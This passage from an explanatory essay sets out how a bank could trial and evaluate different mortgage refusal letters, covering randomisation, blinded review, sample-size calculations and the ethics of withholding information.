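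The bank should try the drafts on volunteers before sending them to real applicants, using cases with planted errors. The British credit experiment is a good model, partly because it included some correct decisions. Without those, a letter that made people challenge every decision would appear to work well. The bank could improve on that design by planting errors in the proportions its audit found and by testing a bare refusal alongside the drafts. It could also have volunteers look up their figures in a folder of payslips and statements, as Aisha would have to, instead of giving them a tidy profile.

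This stage is an inexpensive way to rule out bad drafts of the notice, but it can't show which draft works best, because none of the participants has lost a mortgage or has to find an old letter from a lender.

### Sending real notices and counting the results

The bank should then randomly assign newly refused applicants to a version of the letter by household, since a couple who received different letters might compare them. It should count everyone in the group it assigned them to, including those who never open the letter, because leaving them out would bring back the selection problem that randomising solves.

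The main result should be the number of correct reversals, including those the bank concedes without a formal review, as a share of everyone refused. Random assignment gives both groups about the same proportion of wrong refusals, so the bank can compare the two letters without knowing that proportion. The bank still needs the audit to calculate a correction rate.

Some reversals will be mistakes. Suppose each group has 6,740 people, and the bank reverses 270 refusals under the old letter and 337 under the new one. An independent panel rechecks all 607 reversals and finds 20 unjustified under the old letter and 60 under the new one. Total reversals have risen by 67, but correct reversals have risen by only 27, from 250 to 277. If the audit found that 20 percent of refusals are wrong, each group contains about 1,348 wrong refusals, and the correction rate has risen from 18.5 to 20.5 percent.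 Whether 27 more correct reversals are worth 40 more unjustified loans depends on what a bad loan costs the bank and the borrower. The panel should also recheck a sample of rejected challenges, since a reviewer who turned down good cases would make any notice look ineffective.

Neither the reviewers nor the panel should know which letter a person received, because a reviewer who likes the new letter might be more generous to the people who got it. The letter is hard to conceal, since a challenge that quotes a data table reveals that the person had one. A clerk could copy the person's argument onto a standard form and attach the evidence, as long as the copy keeps whatever detail the new letter helped the person supply. Afterwards the bank can test the blinding by asking reviewers to guess which letter each person received. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has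 failed.

The test should measure delay separately, because a reversal after three weeks may save Aisha's house purchase, but one after nine months probably won't. The bank can report the share of refusals reversed within, say, 30 days and within six months. It can count unfinished cases as not yet reversed, since leaving them out would distort the figures.

A trial can also hide a delay that would appear once every applicant gets the new letter. Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 people a month and its reviewers can handle 600 challenges a month. In the trial, half the applicants get the old letter and 4 percent of them file a challenge. The other half get the new letter and 8 percent file. That makes 600 challenges, which the reviewers can just manage. When everybody gets the new letter, 800 people file each month and the backlog grows by 200 a month. The bank would need to hire more reviewers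 before it switched.

### How many people a trial needs

Reversals are rare as a share of all refusals, so a trial has to be large. A standard approximation for two groups of equal size is

people per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the reversal shares under the old and new notice. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The first number limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent if the notices are equally good, counting differences in either direction. The second gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To detect a rise from 4 to 5 percent:

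7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 6,740 per group

A bank that refuses 2,000 people a month would need nearly seven months to enrol both groups. Smaller lenders could run a joint trial, perhaps through a regulator.

| Change the trial should detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Filing rises from 4% to 8% | 550 |
| Reversals rise from 2.4% to 3.6% of refusals | 3,170 |
| Reversals rise from 4% to 5% of refusals | 6,740 |
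| Correct judgements of test cases rise from 50% to 55% | 1,560 |

The first two rows both describe the improvement in the example of 100,000 refusals. A trial with 550 people per group would probably detect the increase in filing but would have only about a one in five chance of detecting the increase in reversals. The bank might then wrongly conclude that the new letter leads to more filings but no more reversals.

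The last row shows the kind of change the British credit experiment was designed to detect. According to the *Annex. Credit where credit is due*, the FCA planned for 2,215 people in each of four groups to detect a 5-point change from a base of 50 percent. It used a stricter significance level because it was making three comparisons, and at that level the formula gives about 2,080 people per group. The 50 percent base was cautious, since 87.5 percent of judgements in a pre-test had been correct. Even at the stricter level, the experiment needed about a third as many people per group as a trial designed to detect one extra reversal per hundred refusals.

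Differences between groups of applicants are harder still to detect. Suppose the bank wants to know whether the new letter raises reversals by one percentage point more for people with long credit histories than for people with short ones. If each makes up half of its applicants, it needs roughly four times as many people, or about 27,000 per group. Most trials won't be that large, so finding no significant difference doesn't prove that everyone benefits equally. Trials should still report results, with the margin of error, for the groups the organisation has reason to worry about, because a notice can help some groups and not others. In the Indianapolis tax trial, only non-minority homeowners won more reductions.

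### Withholding information from some applicants

A serious objection to a trial is that, if the new letter works, withholding it from the other group will cause some people in that group to lose loans they should have had.

The usual answer is that nobody knows yet which letter is better. This is a good answer for the decision rule, which made people worse at catching errors in the British experiment. It is weaker for the data table, because it's hard to see how Aisha could be better off not knowing that the car loan is in her file. It also stops applying once the audit finds that someone's record is wrong. The bank should then correct the decision immediately and leave that person out of the trial.

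Every version of the notice should contain at least what the law requires and what the bank already sends. The bank can also let everybody see their data on request and randomise only whether the letter includes it. Nobody is then denied the information, but the difference between the groups will be smaller because some people in the comparison group will ask for their data.

With staggered introduction, all offices eventually switch to the new letter, but in random order. A bank with 12 regional offices could switch two each month and compare the offices that have switched with those that haven't. Comparing each office only with its own past would be misleading, since a rise in interest rates could change who applies and how many of them the bank refuses. This design suits an organisation that can't retrain all its staff at once.

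A staggered design needs more people, however, because applicants at the same office resemble one another and share the same reviewers. In a simple trial that randomises whole offices, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of people per office and ρ measures how alike they are. With 100 people per office and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is 1.99, so 6,740 people per group becomes about 13,400. The formula for staggered designs is more complicated, but the required number also increases.

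Staggering also does less for fairness than it seems to, because someone whom a late-switching office refuses in the first month still gets the old letter, and her deadline may pass before the office switches. To treat her equally, the bank would have to send her the new letter later and give her a fresh deadline, which it can promise in any trial, staggered or not. A late reversal of a benefit refusal is nearly as good as an early one if the agency can backdate the benefit, but a late reversal of a mortgage refusal is worth much less to Aisha if somebody else has bought the house. A trial of mortgage notices should therefore be short, and the bank should decide beforehand what result would make it stop early and send everyone the better letter.
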